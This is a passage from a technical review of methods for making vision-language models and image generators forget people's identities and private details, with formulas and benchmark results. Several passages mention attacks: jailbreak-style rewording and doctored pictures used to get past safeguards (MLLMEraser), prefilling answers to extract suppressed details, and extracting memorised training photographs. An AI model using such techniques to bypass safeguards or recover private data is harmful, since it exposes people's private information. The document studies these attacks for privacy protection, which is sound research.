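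The method starts from one photograph of Trump and uses four kinds of training example. The first gives him an invented name, such as Jacob Campbell. When trained on these examples alone, the model recognised him under both names, so the second kind gives a new description of his appearance. The third states a true fact about Trump in text, which keeps the model from losing information associated with his name. The fourth covers unrelated subjects. Training uses LoRA and takes six steps.

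A KL penalty preserves the model's other behavior by keeping its predictions close to the original model's. An ordinary KL penalty would also push the model back toward Trump's real name, because the original model gives that name a high probability. Li and colleagues therefore excluded the tokens of his name from the comparison and skipped the positions where the false name appears.

In tests on new photographs, the edited model no longer recognised him 99% of the time. The best competing method, which trained the model to say "I do not know", reached 58.3%. With a larger LLaVA model, Single Image Unlearning scored 90% and the other methods at most 24.7%. Removing either of the two exceptions from the KL penalty lowered the score by five to seven points, so most of the effect seems to come from the training examples.

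### Choosing which weights or neurons to change

Huo, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *MMUnlearner*, also wanted to remove the face and keep the facts, but they did it by restricting which weights the forgetting may touch. For each weight j, they computed the Fisher information described earlier (the squared gradient of the loss) on two collections of questions. The target collection T shows the person's photograph. The protected collection P covers other people and also asks about the same person by name. The mask is

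$$m_j=\begin{cases}1 & \text{if } F_j(T)/F_j(P)\ge 1\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

Gradient ascent then changes only weights with m_j = 1, while a retain loss can adjust any weight. For example, gradient ascent can change a weight with a value of 4 on the target and 1 on the protected questions, but not one with those values reversed.

Accuracy on MLLMU-Bench is easy to misread because a model can get some of its multiple-choice questions right by guessing. Cai and colleagues found that LLaVA picked the right option 25.2% of the time before it was trained on the invented people. After training, Huo and colleagues' copy of LLaVA reached only 45.8% on the pictures it was meant to forget, so unlearning could remove only the roughly 20 points gained from training. MMUnlearner lowered the score to 31.2%, compared with 43.2% for gradient ascent. With MMUnlearner, accuracy also fell from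 38.4% to 34.2% on questions that gave the name, and from 45.2% to 44.2% on picture questions about other people. In one example, the model mistook an architect in a photograph for a marine biologist but still gave the architect's correct year of birth when asked about her by name.

Gradient ascent did the reverse in this experiment. Huo and colleagues applied it only to questions with pictures, but it damaged answers to questions with names more. In *Modality-Aware Neuron Pruning for Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, Liu, Dou and colleagues (2025) reported the opposite on the same benchmark and LLaVA model. Gradient ascent worked on questions with pictures but left much of the knowledge available by name. Whether a crude method does more damage to answers about pictures or names may depend on details of the training.

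Liu and colleagues wanted both routes closed. Their method, MANU, does no further training. It measures how each neuron in the MLP layers of the encoder and the language model responds to questions with and without a picture, and combines four measures into an importance score I. Neurons then rank by

$$S_n=\frac{I(D_f,n)}{I(D_r,n)+\epsilon}$$

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The method sets the weights of the top few percent to zero.

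Pruning 2% of neurons in LLaVA lowered average accuracy from 49.2% to 38.4% on the forgotten people and from 46.7% to 44.9% on the retained people. Pruning 10% lowered accuracy by another 3.6 points on the forgotten people and another 10.7 points on the retained people. One would expect this if few neurons are specific to a single person.

The scoring formula may also miss some of the most important neurons. Three of its four measures depend on the difference between a neuron's responses to pictures and to text. A neuron that fires equally for an actress's face and her name, as CLIP's multimodal neurons roughly do, would score zero on all three.

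### AIM and the image encoder

Lee and colleagues' method, AIM, edits only the image encoder. They had noticed that in models fine-tuned on the invented people, the decoder's last-layer activations group by person for questions about identity, but by question type for questions about visible things, such as whether someone wears glasses. A change to the picture might therefore disrupt the answers to all identity questions about a person at once without affecting answers about visible details.

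A trained pattern of pixel changes made the model refuse four identity questions. LLaVA also refused all 11 of the other identity questions tested, and Qwen3-VL refused 85% of them. The models refused at most 10% of questions about visible things, but more than a third of LLaVA's answers to these questions no longer matched the meaning of its answers before the pixel changes.

AIM first learns one such pattern, T, that works for all the photographs to be forgotten. Penalties keep it small and make it shift the features of every photograph in a similar direction. Training then changes the encoder until the plain photograph V has the features that V + T had before:

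$$\mathcal L_f(\theta)=\mathbb E_{V}\,\big\lVert E(V;\theta)-E(V+T;\theta_0)\big\rVert^2$$

Here E is the encoder, θ₀ its original weights and θ its current ones. To protect other people without their photographs, AIM relies on a Fisher statistic that the developer computes once, at the end of fine-tuning, while everyone's pictures are still at hand. Subtracting the share of the people to be forgotten leaves an estimate for everyone else. Each training step is then

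$$\Delta\theta=-\eta\,(F_{\mathrm{full}}-F_f)^{-1}g_f$$

where g_f is the gradient of the forget loss and η the learning rate. If one direction matters ten times as much to the remaining people as another, and the forget gradient is the same along both, the step along it is a tenth as long.

After 5% of the people were removed, Qwen3-VL's accuracy fell from 68.0 to 53.6% on questions about them and from 69.0 to 66.4% on questions about the rest. LLaVA's accuracy on the forgotten people fell by only four points. Lee and colleagues also used ReMem, a benchmark designed to make models memorise people thoroughly before removal. There, the share of LLaVA's answers about forgotten people that were exactly right fell from 93.3 to 30.0%, and to 45.2% when the photographs were new and the questions reworded. For retained people it fell from 100 to 76.7%, a large loss that had barely appeared on the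 first benchmark.

The language model does not change, so anyone who types the person's name can still get the facts. Lee and colleagues also found that the model separated identity from visible details only after fine-tuning, so it is unclear whether AIM would work on a celebrity the model learned about in pretraining.

### Removing some facts and keeping others

*SIEVE* has to remove private facts about a man while keeping permitted ones, so it is no use making him unrecognisable.

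The method acts on attention, which combines two things. The attention weights P determine how much each position in the input contributes, and the values V are the content it contributes, so the output is PV. SIEVE pushes the values towards zero when the question is private, and holds them to those of the original model, V₀, when it is permitted. With the average taken over layers, the two losses are

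$$\mathcal L_F=-\lambda_F\,\mathrm{CE}+\lambda_E\,\overline{\lVert V\rVert^2},\qquad \mathcal L_R=\lambda_R\,\mathrm{CE}+\lambda_P\,\overline{\lVert V-V_0\rVert^2}$$

CE is the ordinary training loss on the answer, with its sign reversed for private questions, as in gradient ascent. Each λ sets the strength of its term.

On LLaVA, accuracy on private questions with a picture fell from 69.7% to 20.1%, while accuracy on permitted questions fell only from 43.8% to 39.2%. Without the term that protects the old values, accuracy on permitted questions fell to 18.5%. When questions gave the person's name instead of a picture, accuracy fell from 48.3% to 24.2% on private facts and stayed near 49% on permitted ones.

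But LLaVA's forgetting did not carry over well to altered photographs and reworded questions, where its score fell only from 50.2% to 44.4%. Qwen2-VL's forgetting carried over much better, with its score falling from 45.6% to 28.0%. The LLaVA result suggests that the model had partly learned to avoid particular questions.

The difficulty may be structural. In models like LLaVA, the picture usually comes before the question, and each position can draw only on earlier ones. The values at the picture's positions are then the same for the private and the permitted question, and the two losses push them in opposite directions. The model can treat the two questions differently only at later positions, where the values also depend on the question's wording.

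### Steering at run time

Another method leaves the weights alone and corrects the activations each time the model runs. *MLLMEraser* (Ding, Wu and colleagues, 2025) does this by adding a direction, d, that leads to refusal. To find d, the researchers averaged the model's activations when it refused harmful requests that came with normal pictures, and again when it complied because they had reworded the requests and doctored the pictures to get past its safeguards. The difference between the two averages is d.

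Adding d to everything would make the model refuse everything, so the correction depends on the activations h:

$$\tilde h=h+\lambda Wh,\qquad Wh\approx d \text{ on the forget set},\qquad Wh=0 \text{ on the retain set}$$

Finding the matrix W is a least-squares problem with a constraint. If all the activations for retained people lay in one plane, W's output would depend only on the part of an activation perpendicular to that plane. A forgotten person whose activations also lay entirely in the plane would therefore be impossible to steer. A larger retain set leaves fewer directions free for steering.

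Ding and colleagues reported that their method made LLaVA-1.5 and Qwen2.5-VL forget more than retraining methods did, while using less compute and doing little damage to the models' other abilities. An operator can add it quickly and reverse it if a request turns out to be mistaken. Like SAUCE, it suppresses information rather than erasing it. The direction d is not specific to any person, so W alone determines who triggers the refusal. A company that published W would therefore give others a partial detector for the people who had asked to be forgotten.

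### What should the model say afterwards?

One common method is to train the model to decline questions about the person. *Cross-Modal Attention Guided Unlearning in Vision-Language Models* (2025) pairs private questions with replies such as "I cannot answer this question" and keeps training on the correct answers to ordinary questions about the same image. Refusals are at least honest, but the model can easily start refusing other questions too. When Cai and colleagues trained LLaVA to prefer "I don't know", the overlap between the correct wording and its answers about people it was meant to remember fell from 49.7% to 5.7%. Zhang and colleagues saw language models decline commonsense questions after similar training.

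Li and colleagues also found that more refusal training hardly changed the probability the model assigned to Trump's name, which suggests that it had learned little more than a stock reply. A stock reply is also noticeable, so if a model discusses everybody except one woman, a user can guess that she asked for removal. *Which Concepts to Forget and How to Refuse?* (2026) bases each refusal on what the picture and the question contain, including when removal requests arrive one after another. This makes the replies more relevant, but they are still recognisable as refusals.

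An invented name avoids this problem but, like SAUCE and PAVA, it makes the model give a false answer about a real person. If a real Jacob Campbell exists, the answer is false about him too. Li and colleagues argue that a model never trained on Trump would also make such mistakes. Their own 190 photographs weaken this argument, because the typical answers included "man" and "woman", which are not false.

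Describing only what is visible seems the safest of the three options for a photograph. *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that edits to the decoder tend to leave a model making claims with no basis in the picture. Its method changes the image encoder instead, using reinforcement learning to reward a correct but more general description as the fallback. For a photograph of a senator, that could mean an answer such as "a woman in a grey jacket at a lectern". But a question such as "Where was she born?" has no visible answer, so the model has to either guess or say that it can't tell.

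Cai and colleagues let the model itself show how it would answer about a stranger. Their method, ViKeR, asks the original model the private question with photographs of unrelated people and averages its predictions for each token of the answer. "The person was born in" stays likely whoever is in the picture, while "Copenhagen" does not. ViKeR then runs gradient ascent with a KL penalty towards these averages. For each token of the original answer, this multiplies the push by

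$$1-\lambda\bar p$$

where p̄ is the token's average probability with the strangers' photographs and λ lies between 0 and 1. With λ at 0.9, a word of ordinary grammar with p̄ near 1 gets a tenth of the usual push, and a place name with p̄ at 0.05 gets about 96% of it. On MLLMU-Bench, ViKeR left 30.4% accuracy on the forgotten people, close to the 25.2% of a model that had never learned about them. It also kept more about everyone else than gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation or refusal training did. The result is still a model that guesses, but its guesses resemble those it would make about anyone.

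### Damage to related knowledge

Researchers usually check for side effects with general benchmarks and a sample of retained people. *Exploring and Bridging Knowledge Holes in Unlearned Multimodal Large Language Models* (You, Chen and colleagues, 2026) showed that such checks can miss severe damage close to the forget set. The paper defines a "knowledge hole" as a harmless question that the model answered well before the removal but badly afterwards, because the question's representation lies near the forgotten material.

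The researchers tried to make LLaVA forget 6,128 unsafe questions and answers with pictures (the forget set), and used school science questions as the retain set. They tried refusal training and RMU, a method that disrupts the model's internal activations on the forget set. LLaVA's scores on three standard benchmarks dropped only modestly. To look for unintended damage, the researchers also wrote harmless tasks that used patterns from the forbidden answers, such as giving step-by-step instructions or the phrase "fill A with B". Answer quality on these tasks fell steeply with both methods, and by more than 79% with RMU.

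They repaired most of this by protecting the general patterns. Their method filters the strongest shared directions out of the activations before applying the forget loss. It also retrains the model on the forbidden examples, with the key nouns masked and the picture blank, so that the model relearns the form of the examples without their content. Answer quality returned to over 98% of the original, and the model still gave no harmful answers on the safety test.

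Nobody in this study removed a person, so the size of the effect for people is unknown. It would most likely appear in answers about relatives, colleagues and lookalikes, or about anyone whose biography is phrased like the forgotten one. There are already signs of side effects. In an example from SIEVE, models treated with gradient difference and MMUnlearner to remove a person's profession also gave the wrong hobby. *Null Space Constrained Contrastive Visual Forgetting for MLLM Unlearning* (2026) shows grammatical errors and contradictions in answers after gradient ascent, MANU and MMUnlearner, and some loss of ability on pictures that were not targets.

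After Li and colleagues made a model forget Donald Trump, it also misidentified Melania Trump in a photograph of the Trump family. When they cropped the photograph to her alone, the model recognised her and correctly stated whom she had married. They considered this a benefit and suggested that the model had been using Donald Trump to identify her. For Melania Trump, who had not asked to be forgotten, it is a side effect that a test with single portraits would not reveal.

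### Needing other people's data

Most of these methods protect the people who remain by training or measuring on their data. The table shows what a developer needs when a removal request arrives.

| Method | Data about the person | Data about others | What it changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent, negative preference optimisation | Photographs, questions, answers | None | All trainable weights |
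| Gradient difference, KL penalty | Photographs, questions, answers | Photographs, questions, answers | All trainable weights |
| Single Image Unlearning | One photograph, one fact | A few unrelated examples | Small additions to the weights |
| MMUnlearner | Photographs, and questions with and without them | Photographs, questions, answers | Mainly weights that the mask selects |
| MANU | Questions with and without photographs | The same | Neurons, by setting them to zero |
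| AIM | Photographs, kinds of fact to remove | A statistic computed in advance | Image encoder |
| SIEVE | Private and permitted questions, with answers | Further retained questions, if any | Weights, so as to suppress attention values |
| MLLMEraser | Activations on the forget set | Activations on the retain set | No weights |
| ViKeR | Photographs, questions, answers | A few unrelated photographs | All trainable weights |

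In experiments, the retain set is the rest of the invented people. Ko and colleagues pointed out that a company with a deployed model may lack such data. Anyone whose data the company does keep can also request removal.

To train a model to forget a woman's address with gradient ascent or SIEVE, the developer has to know the address. With AIM, the developer needs only her photographs and the kind of fact to remove, such as "address" or "occupation".

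AIM can do without the retain set only if the developer stored the Fisher statistic beforehand. Handling removal requests in sequence also lowers accuracy on questions about retained people. After a second batch of removals on ReMem, LLaVA gave exact answers to 69.3% of these questions, down from 76.7% after the first. ViKeR takes less preparation than AIM because it needs only a handful of unlabeled photographs of unrelated people.

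Some published comparisons also have a hidden need for data. Huo and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both describe a version of negative preference optimisation that uses an "oracle" model fine-tuned only on the retain set. Training such a model takes little compute with 500 invented profiles. For a person who was in the pretraining data, the equivalent would be a model trained from scratch without her data, and a developer who already had that model would not need unlearning.

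## Can identity be removed from the image encoder?

A decoder never receives a photograph itself, only the numbers that the image encoder computes from it. Let E be the encoder, D everything after it, and q the user's question. If two photographs x and x′ have the same encoding, then

$$E(x)=E(x')\;\Rightarrow\;D(E(x),q)=D(E(x'),q)$$

regardless of what D has learned. If an encoder gave an actress's photographs the same encodings as photographs of strangers, no decoder could name her from a picture, including one that somebody trained later. An edit to the decoder can't offer this, because the encoder still passes on whatever distinguishes her.

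Real encodings never match exactly, so removing identity depends on whether the remaining differences are enough to recognise the person. Hair, clothing or a famous setting may also identify them. Developers who blurred faces before training had a similar aim, but their models still learned to name people.

An engineer might want an encoder that can't tell any faces apart, or one that can't recognize one particular person but still recognizes everyone else. The first is easier because the edit doesn't have to preserve recognition of anyone.

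### Making all faces hard to tell apart

Companies that check identity documents look for doctored pictures and reused backgrounds, but privacy rules often keep them from using face recognition. George and colleagues therefore measured how well general-purpose encoders can match faces. Besides CLIP, they tested DINOv2 and DINOv3, which learn from pictures without captions, and SSCD, which detects copies of an image.

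The experiment used 480 people from each of two photo collections, with 20 photographs per person. In each collection, it used 320 people to train a linear map that brings photographs of the same person closer together, 80 to set the matching threshold, and the remaining 80 to test the matcher on people not used in either earlier step. CLIP matched more same-person pairs than the other three encoders.

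To test how much the surroundings contributed, the researchers cropped each picture so that the face filled a third of it, then blurred either the face or a ring of equal area around it. Blurring the face reduced similarity more than blurring the ring in face recognition systems, but the two had roughly equal effects in the general encoders. In another test, the researchers pasted a different person's face into the same scene. Even with very little background visible, the general encoders produced a higher similarity between this picture and the original than between the original and a photograph of the original person elsewhere.

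Their remedy is a projection that deletes the directions in which people differ. For each person i, they average the embeddings of that person's photographs to get μ_i, then subtract the average over all people. These differences form the columns of a matrix M. A singular value decomposition of M ranks the directions by how much people vary along them, and the top r directions form the matrix U_r. The new embedding of a photograph z is

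$$P=I-U_rU_r^{\top},\qquad \tilde z=\frac{Pz}{\lVert Pz\rVert}$$

Suppose an embedding has only two numbers. One woman's photographs lie at (2, 1) and (2, −1), and another's at (−2, 3) and (−2, −3). Their averages are (2, 0) and (−2, 0), which differ only along the first axis, so U_r is the single column (1, 0). The projection sets the first number to zero. On the remaining axis, the first woman's photographs lie at 1 and −1, and the second woman's at 3 and −3. Both pairs average zero, so no single cut-off on this axis separates the two women.

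A matcher that squares the remaining number can still separate them, because it gets 1 for the first woman and 9 for the second. This is why the guarantee covers only linear attackers: the projection aligns people's averages but not the way their photographs spread around those averages. (Rescaling to unit length would hide the difference in this tiny example. With hundreds of dimensions, people can still differ in the directions in which their photographs spread.)

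The table shows the share of same-person pairs that the linear matcher accepted before and after the projection, with 16 training photographs per person.

| Encoder | Directions removed | CelebA | VGGFace2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 192 of 512 | 19.8% → 13.0% | 14.1% → 2.3% |
| DINOv2 | 256 of 768 | 5.7% → 4.4% | 1.6% → 1.5% |
| DINOv3 | 192 of 384 | 6.8% → 2.8% | 5.6% → 0.5% |
| SSCD | 192 of 512 | 9.8% → 4.4% | 4.5% → 0.5% |

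CLIP kept about two-thirds of its matching ability on CelebA, although George and colleagues describe the results as a fall to "low single digits" on both collections. Even the linear guarantee is only approximate for new people, because their averages may differ in directions that did not appear among the 320 training people. The measurements are also noisy. In a separate series of runs with the same settings, CLIP started at 7.3% on CelebA and fell to 3.5%. The CelebA test had only about 6,400 pairs of strangers, too few to check a false-match rate of one in 10,000.

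The researchers argue that identity occupies a compact set of directions that different collections share. The set doesn't seem very compact, since it takes up more than a third of CLIP's dimensions. As evidence that it is shared, they report a cosine of 0.9998 between the best-aligned directions from the two collections. However, two random sets of 192 directions in a 512-dimensional space would contain a pair with a cosine of about 0.97. Better evidence is that the projection fitted on VGGFace2 reduced CLIP's matching on CelebA to 10.2%, slightly lower than CelebA's own projection did.

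George and colleagues also trained a small non-linear network as the matcher. On CelebA with CLIP, it accepted 26.9% of same-person pairs before the projection and 0.5% afterwards. The 0.5% is not reassuring, because the linear matcher still accepted 13.0%. A non-linear network can in principle do anything a linear map can, so this one missed information that was still there. They say that the result is no guarantee against non-linear attackers.

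Attempts to reconstruct a face from an embedding had rarely worked on these encoders, and the projection barely affected them. It also did little harm to ordinary image classification. CLIP kept at least 98% of its accuracy, though DINOv3 lost 6.5% on one of two measures. SSCD still found 95% as many copied images as before.

The researchers did not test whether the projection also removes information about expression, age or clothing. Averaging a person's photographs should cancel most of what changes between them, such as expression and clothes, so the projection may leave most of that information in place. Sex, skin colour and approximate age stay much the same across the photographs, so the projection probably removes some of that information along with identity.

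If a company stores only the projected embeddings, nobody can recover the deleted directions from its database. But the encoder is unchanged, so anyone who has it and the photographs can compute the original embeddings.

### Retraining the encoder to forget one person

*Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* presents HFRU, a method that trains the encoder and leaves the decoder frozen. The paper argues that if the encoder still represents Alex Ferguson, the model may avoid naming him in a picture but still answer "yes" when asked whether the picture shows him.

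In the first stage, the model describes a photograph of the person to be forgotten, and a program replaces his name with one from the retain set. The encoder then trains on the false description, which weakens the connection between his face and his name. In the second stage, the model generates five answers to each question, and each answer y receives a reward:

$$R(y)=-\lambda_1\,n(y)+\lambda_2\,h(y)$$

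Here n is the number of mentions of his name or a synonym, and h is 1 if the answer contains a correct but more general term, such as "man". For photographs of people the model should still be able to identify, an answer scores 1 if it contains the right name.

Training adjusts each reward by subtracting its group's mean and dividing by the group's standard deviation. If both λs are 1, two of the five answers name him, and the other three only call him "a man", the rewards are −1, −1, 1, 1 and 1. Their mean is 0.2 and their standard deviation is 0.98, so the two answers that name him score −1.22 and the other three score +0.82. Training therefore changes the encoder to make the general description more likely.

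The HFRU experiments used a small Qwen2.5-VL model and ten people from VGGFace2. The reported percentages are consistent with a split of three people to forget and seven to keep.

| Encoder training | Forgotten people not named | Others named | Forgotten people not confirmed in yes-or-no questions | Others confirmed | Answers unrelated to the picture |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.3% | 80.6% | 1.3% | 99.3% | 3.7% |
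| First stage only | 99.7% | 90.7% | 91.7% | 75.1% | 86.7% |
| Second stage only | 99.7% | 99.4% | 50.3% | 99.9% | 0.0% |
| Both stages | 99.7% | 99.7% | 96.3% | 99.3% | 1.3% |

With the second stage alone, the model still confirmed the forgotten people's names about half the time, so the false descriptions in the first stage evidently caused much of the loss of recognition. The second stage then stopped the model from giving answers unrelated to the picture. Scores on four general benchmarks hardly changed. When the researchers also trained the decoder, the model forgot much less on yes-or-no questions, probably because the decoder could learn to avoid a name while the encoder's representations stayed the same. Lin and colleagues also describe encoder-only training as stronger on such questions, though this doesn't show whether the names would return after further training.

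HFRU's rewards depend only on the model's answers, so the encoder doesn't have to represent a forgotten man's photographs as it would a stranger's. It could give them an unusual representation that the frozen decoder happens to describe as "a man". A new classifier might still detect that representation, and someone could then attach his name to it again. To rule this out, the researchers would have had to train a new classifier on the edited encoder's output.

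The test of side effects is also narrow. The rewards trained the model to name the seven retained people, so it named them more often after the procedure than before. This result is little evidence of how the procedure affects recognition of the thousands of other people the model may recognise, or of anyone who resembles the three forgotten people.

### Changing a single layer

Cai, Tan and Asif (2024), in *Targeted Unlearning with Single Layer Unlearning Gradient*, proposed a much cheaper edit, SLUG, which changes one layer in one direction. It starts with the average similarity s between a person's photographs and the captions that name them. For each layer with weights θ_ℓ, it computes the gradient g_f of s, and the gradient g_r of CLIP's ordinary training loss on other image-caption pairs. Two numbers then describe the layer:

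$$\text{importance}=\frac{\lVert g_f\rVert}{\lVert\theta_\ell\rVert},\qquad \text{alignment}=\cos(g_f,g_r)$$

A good layer has high importance, so that a small change has a large effect on the person, and low alignment, so that the change does little to anyone else. SLUG shortlists the layers that offer the best trade-offs and updates one of them:

$$\theta_\ell\leftarrow\theta_\ell-\lambda g_f$$

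A ten-step search finds a λ large enough to remove the person without harming performance on a small validation set. The gradients need to be computed only once.

CLIP's top-choice accuracy in naming the target celebrity fell from 73.1% to zero, while its accuracy on a wider set of celebrities fell from 61.4% to 58.3%. Object recognition barely changed. The choice of layer mattered, since applying a similar step to all layers left celebrity accuracy at 53.7%, and choosing a layer by importance alone left it at 42.0%.

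For LLaVA-1.5, the researchers edited only the image encoder and removed ten celebrities one at a time. The model named them in 99.5% of photographs before the edits and in 2.8% on average afterwards. The side effects were larger than for CLIP. A perception score fell from 1,481 to 1,296 on average, and to 1,178 when Lady Gaga was removed. The forget set for each celebrity contained between 1,000 and 6,000 captioned photographs, more than a private person could supply.

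SLUG did much worse as a comparison method in the HFRU experiments. The edited Qwen model left out the forgotten names 95.7% of the time, but it named the other people in only 22.3% of cases and still confirmed the forgotten names in about 88% of yes-or-no questions. Its average benchmark score fell from 59.9 to 26.3. SLUG relies on CLIP's text encoder to compute the similarities, so it may not suit an encoder that was later trained with a decoder. Cai, Tan and Asif do not claim that SLUG erases a person completely, and they expect adversarial prompts could recover some of the information.

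### Removing private details from CLIP

All these experiments lack a version of the model that never learned about the person. Selvas-Sala, Kang and Gomez (2026) built one in *SALMUBench*. They generated about 60,000 pictures of 774 invented people and captioned each with a name and one private detail, such as a phone number, job or blood type. They then trained two CLIP models from scratch on the same set of about 400 million ordinary image-caption pairs, adding the invented people to only one model's training data. Training each model took about 65 hours on 128 high-end graphics processors.

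In the benchmark, a method must remove some people entirely and half the private details of others. The benchmark also includes people the method never processes, to test for unintended forgetting. The table shows the average similarity between pictures and their private captions for some of the nine methods.

| Model | People or details to forget | Untargeted people | Object recognition |
|---|---|---|---|
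| Trained on the invented people | 0.322 | 0.321 | 63.8% |
| Never trained on them | 0.142 | 0.143 | 63.3% |
| Further training with harmless captions | 0.288 | 0.288 | 62.9% |
| VLUnlearn | 0.210 | 0.210 | 63.8% |
| CLIPErase | 0.023 | 0.024 | 63.4% |
| Direct minimisation of similarity | −0.429 | −0.420 | 61.5% |

A successful method would bring the first column down to about 0.142 and leave the second at about 0.321. For every method tested, the two columns moved together and differed by at most 0.009. The methods seem to have weakened the connection between faces and private captions in general, rather than only for the people they were supposed to remove. VLUnlearn and CLIPErase did almost no damage to object recognition, so an ordinary test of it would not have revealed this.

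Some methods also pushed accuracy below that of the model that had never learned about the invented people. That model picked the right name for 1.1% of the pictures, and random guessing among the several hundred names would be right about 0.2% of the time. After CLIPErase, the rate was 0.0%. Avoiding the right name in this way could reveal who had asked for removal, just as a stock refusal could.

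Each invented person appeared in about 80 pictures, and the training captions were all short statements of private facts. Real people's captions vary more, which might make the people easier for a method to tell apart. Selvas-Sala and colleagues have not yet added a test of how quickly the removed details return with further training.

### Erasing what the model can read

A phone number printed beside a portrait poses a related problem, because the model can read it without having memorised it. In *Beyond Output Suppression*, Cao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained models to leave out such details, then gave them the opening of the answer that the original model would have produced. After ordinary fine-tuning, Qwen2.5-VL revealed none of the details in normal use but 94.0% of them when given that opening, and a LLaVA-OneVision model revealed 80.0%. Fine-tuning had changed the image activations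 little except in the last few layers, and the model had already extracted most of the private text before then.

Their own method, visual intrinsic privacy erasure, uses pairs of pictures that are identical except that one has the private text removed. Let f_p and f_m be the average activations for the two pictures at a chosen layer. Training reduces

$$\mathcal L_{\text{erase}}=\lambda\,\big\lVert(I-P_S)(f_p-f_m)\big\rVert$$

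where P_S projects onto the direction of a harmless picture's activations, plus two random directions that loosen the constraint. The loss therefore penalises differences caused by the private text but tolerates those that lie in directions ordinary pictures use. A second loss trains the model to give the same answer for both pictures.

With the opening supplied, the two models revealed at most 0.04% of the details. On a different set of private images, they revealed 6.5% and 8.7%, down from 67% and 82% before training. Gradient ascent also passed this test on the original images, but it reduced LLaVA's score on open-ended reading questions from 0.329 to 0.125, compared with 0.301 for the new method.

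This work targets printed text, not faces. Its erasure loss compares activations at the image positions inside the language model rather than the image encoder's output. The same loss could in principle apply to identity if f_m came from a copy of the photograph with the face replaced by a stranger's. Unlike HFRU's rewards, it would then penalise the model for representing the two faces differently.

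### Costs and remaining knowledge

HFRU's edit to the image encoder left general benchmarks almost unchanged. Ko and colleagues, however, found that knowledge about people overlaps most with ordinary vision in the encoder and projector, which suggests that editing the encoder should damage ordinary vision. The two findings are compatible because the overlap measure squares the gradients, which discards their signs. Suppose that, on two weights, the gradient for identity is (1, 1) and the gradient for hair colour is (1, −1). Squaring makes both (1, 1), an overlap of 100%. But the original gradients are perpendicular, so a small step along the identity gradient leaves answers about hair colour almost unchanged. SLUG's alignment score keeps the signs and can be used to find such steps, although larger ones may still do damage.

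General benchmarks can miss damage to a model's ability to describe photographs of the forgotten person. Lee and colleagues tested for this in LLaVA after applying AIM, their encoder-only method, by asking about visible details such as glasses and clothing. With AIM, 82.7% of the answers kept their earlier meaning, compared with 66.2% for negative preference optimisation and 33.3% for MMUnlearner. The test did not give separate results for expression or age. None of the encoder studies specifically tested lookalikes, who would be the people most likely to be affected by an edit aimed at one face.

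AIM's results also show that changing the encoder does not guarantee erasure. On the ReMem benchmark, AIM cut LLaVA's exactly correct answers about people it was meant to forget by about two-thirds. But a score for how strongly the model's probabilities favoured the memorised answers fell only from 56.9 to 54.4. Lee and colleagues attribute the small drop to the constraint that protects other people, which keeps each change to the encoder small.

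Even after a perfect edit to the image encoder, a user could still get facts about a person by asking for them by name. *What Does It Mean to Forget a Person?* tested unlearning in three sizes of Qwen3-VL by changing only the vision weights, only the language weights, or both. Neither set of weights consistently controlled access to an identity, and changing both did not reliably work better than changing one. Lee and colleagues suggest pairing AIM with a separate method for the language model, but did not test the combination.

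## Can an image generator be made unable to depict a named person?

People usually get a picture of an actress from a text-to-image generator by typing her name, and most removal methods try to stop that name from producing her face. Researchers call this concept erasure, though many of the methods only suppress the likeness, in this report's sense of the word. Most of the measurements on people come from one model, Stable Diffusion 1.4, released in 2022.

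### How a name shapes the picture

At each of perhaps 50 steps, a generator's denoising network predicts which part of the current picture is noise, so that the program can remove some of it. The prompt, which the text encoder has turned into one embedding per token, influences these predictions through cross-attention layers, as Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, explain. Each layer has two matrices, W_k and W_v, which turn the embedding c_i of a token into a key and a value. Each region of the unfinished picture supplies a query q, and the layer adds up the values according to how well their keys match it. Leaving out a scaling constant,

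$$k_i=W_kc_i,\qquad v_i=W_vc_i,\qquad o=\sum_i a_iv_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp(q\cdot k_i)}{\sum_j\exp(q\cdot k_j)}$$

The keys determine where in the picture a word has an effect, and the values determine what it adds there. If the token "Clinton" has a weight of 0.9 in a region where a face is forming, what the prompt adds to that region is mostly the value for "Clinton".

The text encoder mixes information between the words of a prompt, so tokens outside a person's name also carry information about it. In *MACE*, Lu, Wang and colleagues (2024) replaced the embedding of "puppy" with that of the marker at the end of the prompt, and Stable Diffusion still drew a puppy. An edit that affects only the name's tokens may therefore leave enough information in the neighbouring words to produce the person's face.

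Identity also appears fairly late in generation. Lu and colleagues give the example of the actors Paul Walker and Paul Wesley. For either name, the first steps produce a vague outline that could become almost anyone, and later steps add the details that distinguish the two men.

### Memorised photographs

Some generators can nearly reproduce particular photographs from their training data. In *Extracting Training Data from Diffusion Models*, Nasr, Hayes and colleagues (2023) took the captions of the 350,000 most duplicated images in Stable Diffusion's training data and generated 500 pictures from each. Different random noise normally produces different pictures, so when at least ten of the 500 were nearly identical, they suspected a memorised image and compared it with the training data. They found 109 near-copies, 58% of which were photographs with a recognisable person as the main subject.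 For instance, the prompt "Ann Graham Lotz" reproduced the American evangelist's profile picture from Wikipedia.

That is about 0.03% of the captions they tried, even though they chose the images most likely to be memorised. Most of the copied images appeared at least 100 times in the training data. Imagen, a larger model from Google, memorised more. It reproduced 23 of the 1,000 most duplicated images and three of the 500 most unusual ones. Those three had each appeared only once.

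An image generator learns much more about people than the number of photographs it copies would suggest. When Nasr and colleagues asked Stable Diffusion for a photograph of Barack Obama, it produced an obvious likeness that was not close to any single training image. Preventing the model from copying photographs would not remove its ability to produce such likenesses, so the removal methods described below target that ability.

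### Training the model away from a name

Erased Stable Diffusion, or ESD, which Rohit Gandikota and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs the person's name but no photographs. A frozen copy of the original network predicts the noise in an unfinished picture x_t twice, once with the name c as the prompt and once with no prompt. The difference between the predictions shows how the name changes the picture, and ESD trains the edited network to make the opposite change. *FlowErase-RL* (2026) gives the loss as

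$$\mathcal L_{\mathrm{ESD}}=\mathbb E\Big\lVert \epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)-\big(\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)]\big)\Big\rVert^2$$

where t is the step, θ* the original weights, θ the edited ones and η the strength of the push. If the original network predicts 0.5 for some value with the name and 0.2 without it, and η is 1, the edited network has to predict −0.1 when it receives the name.

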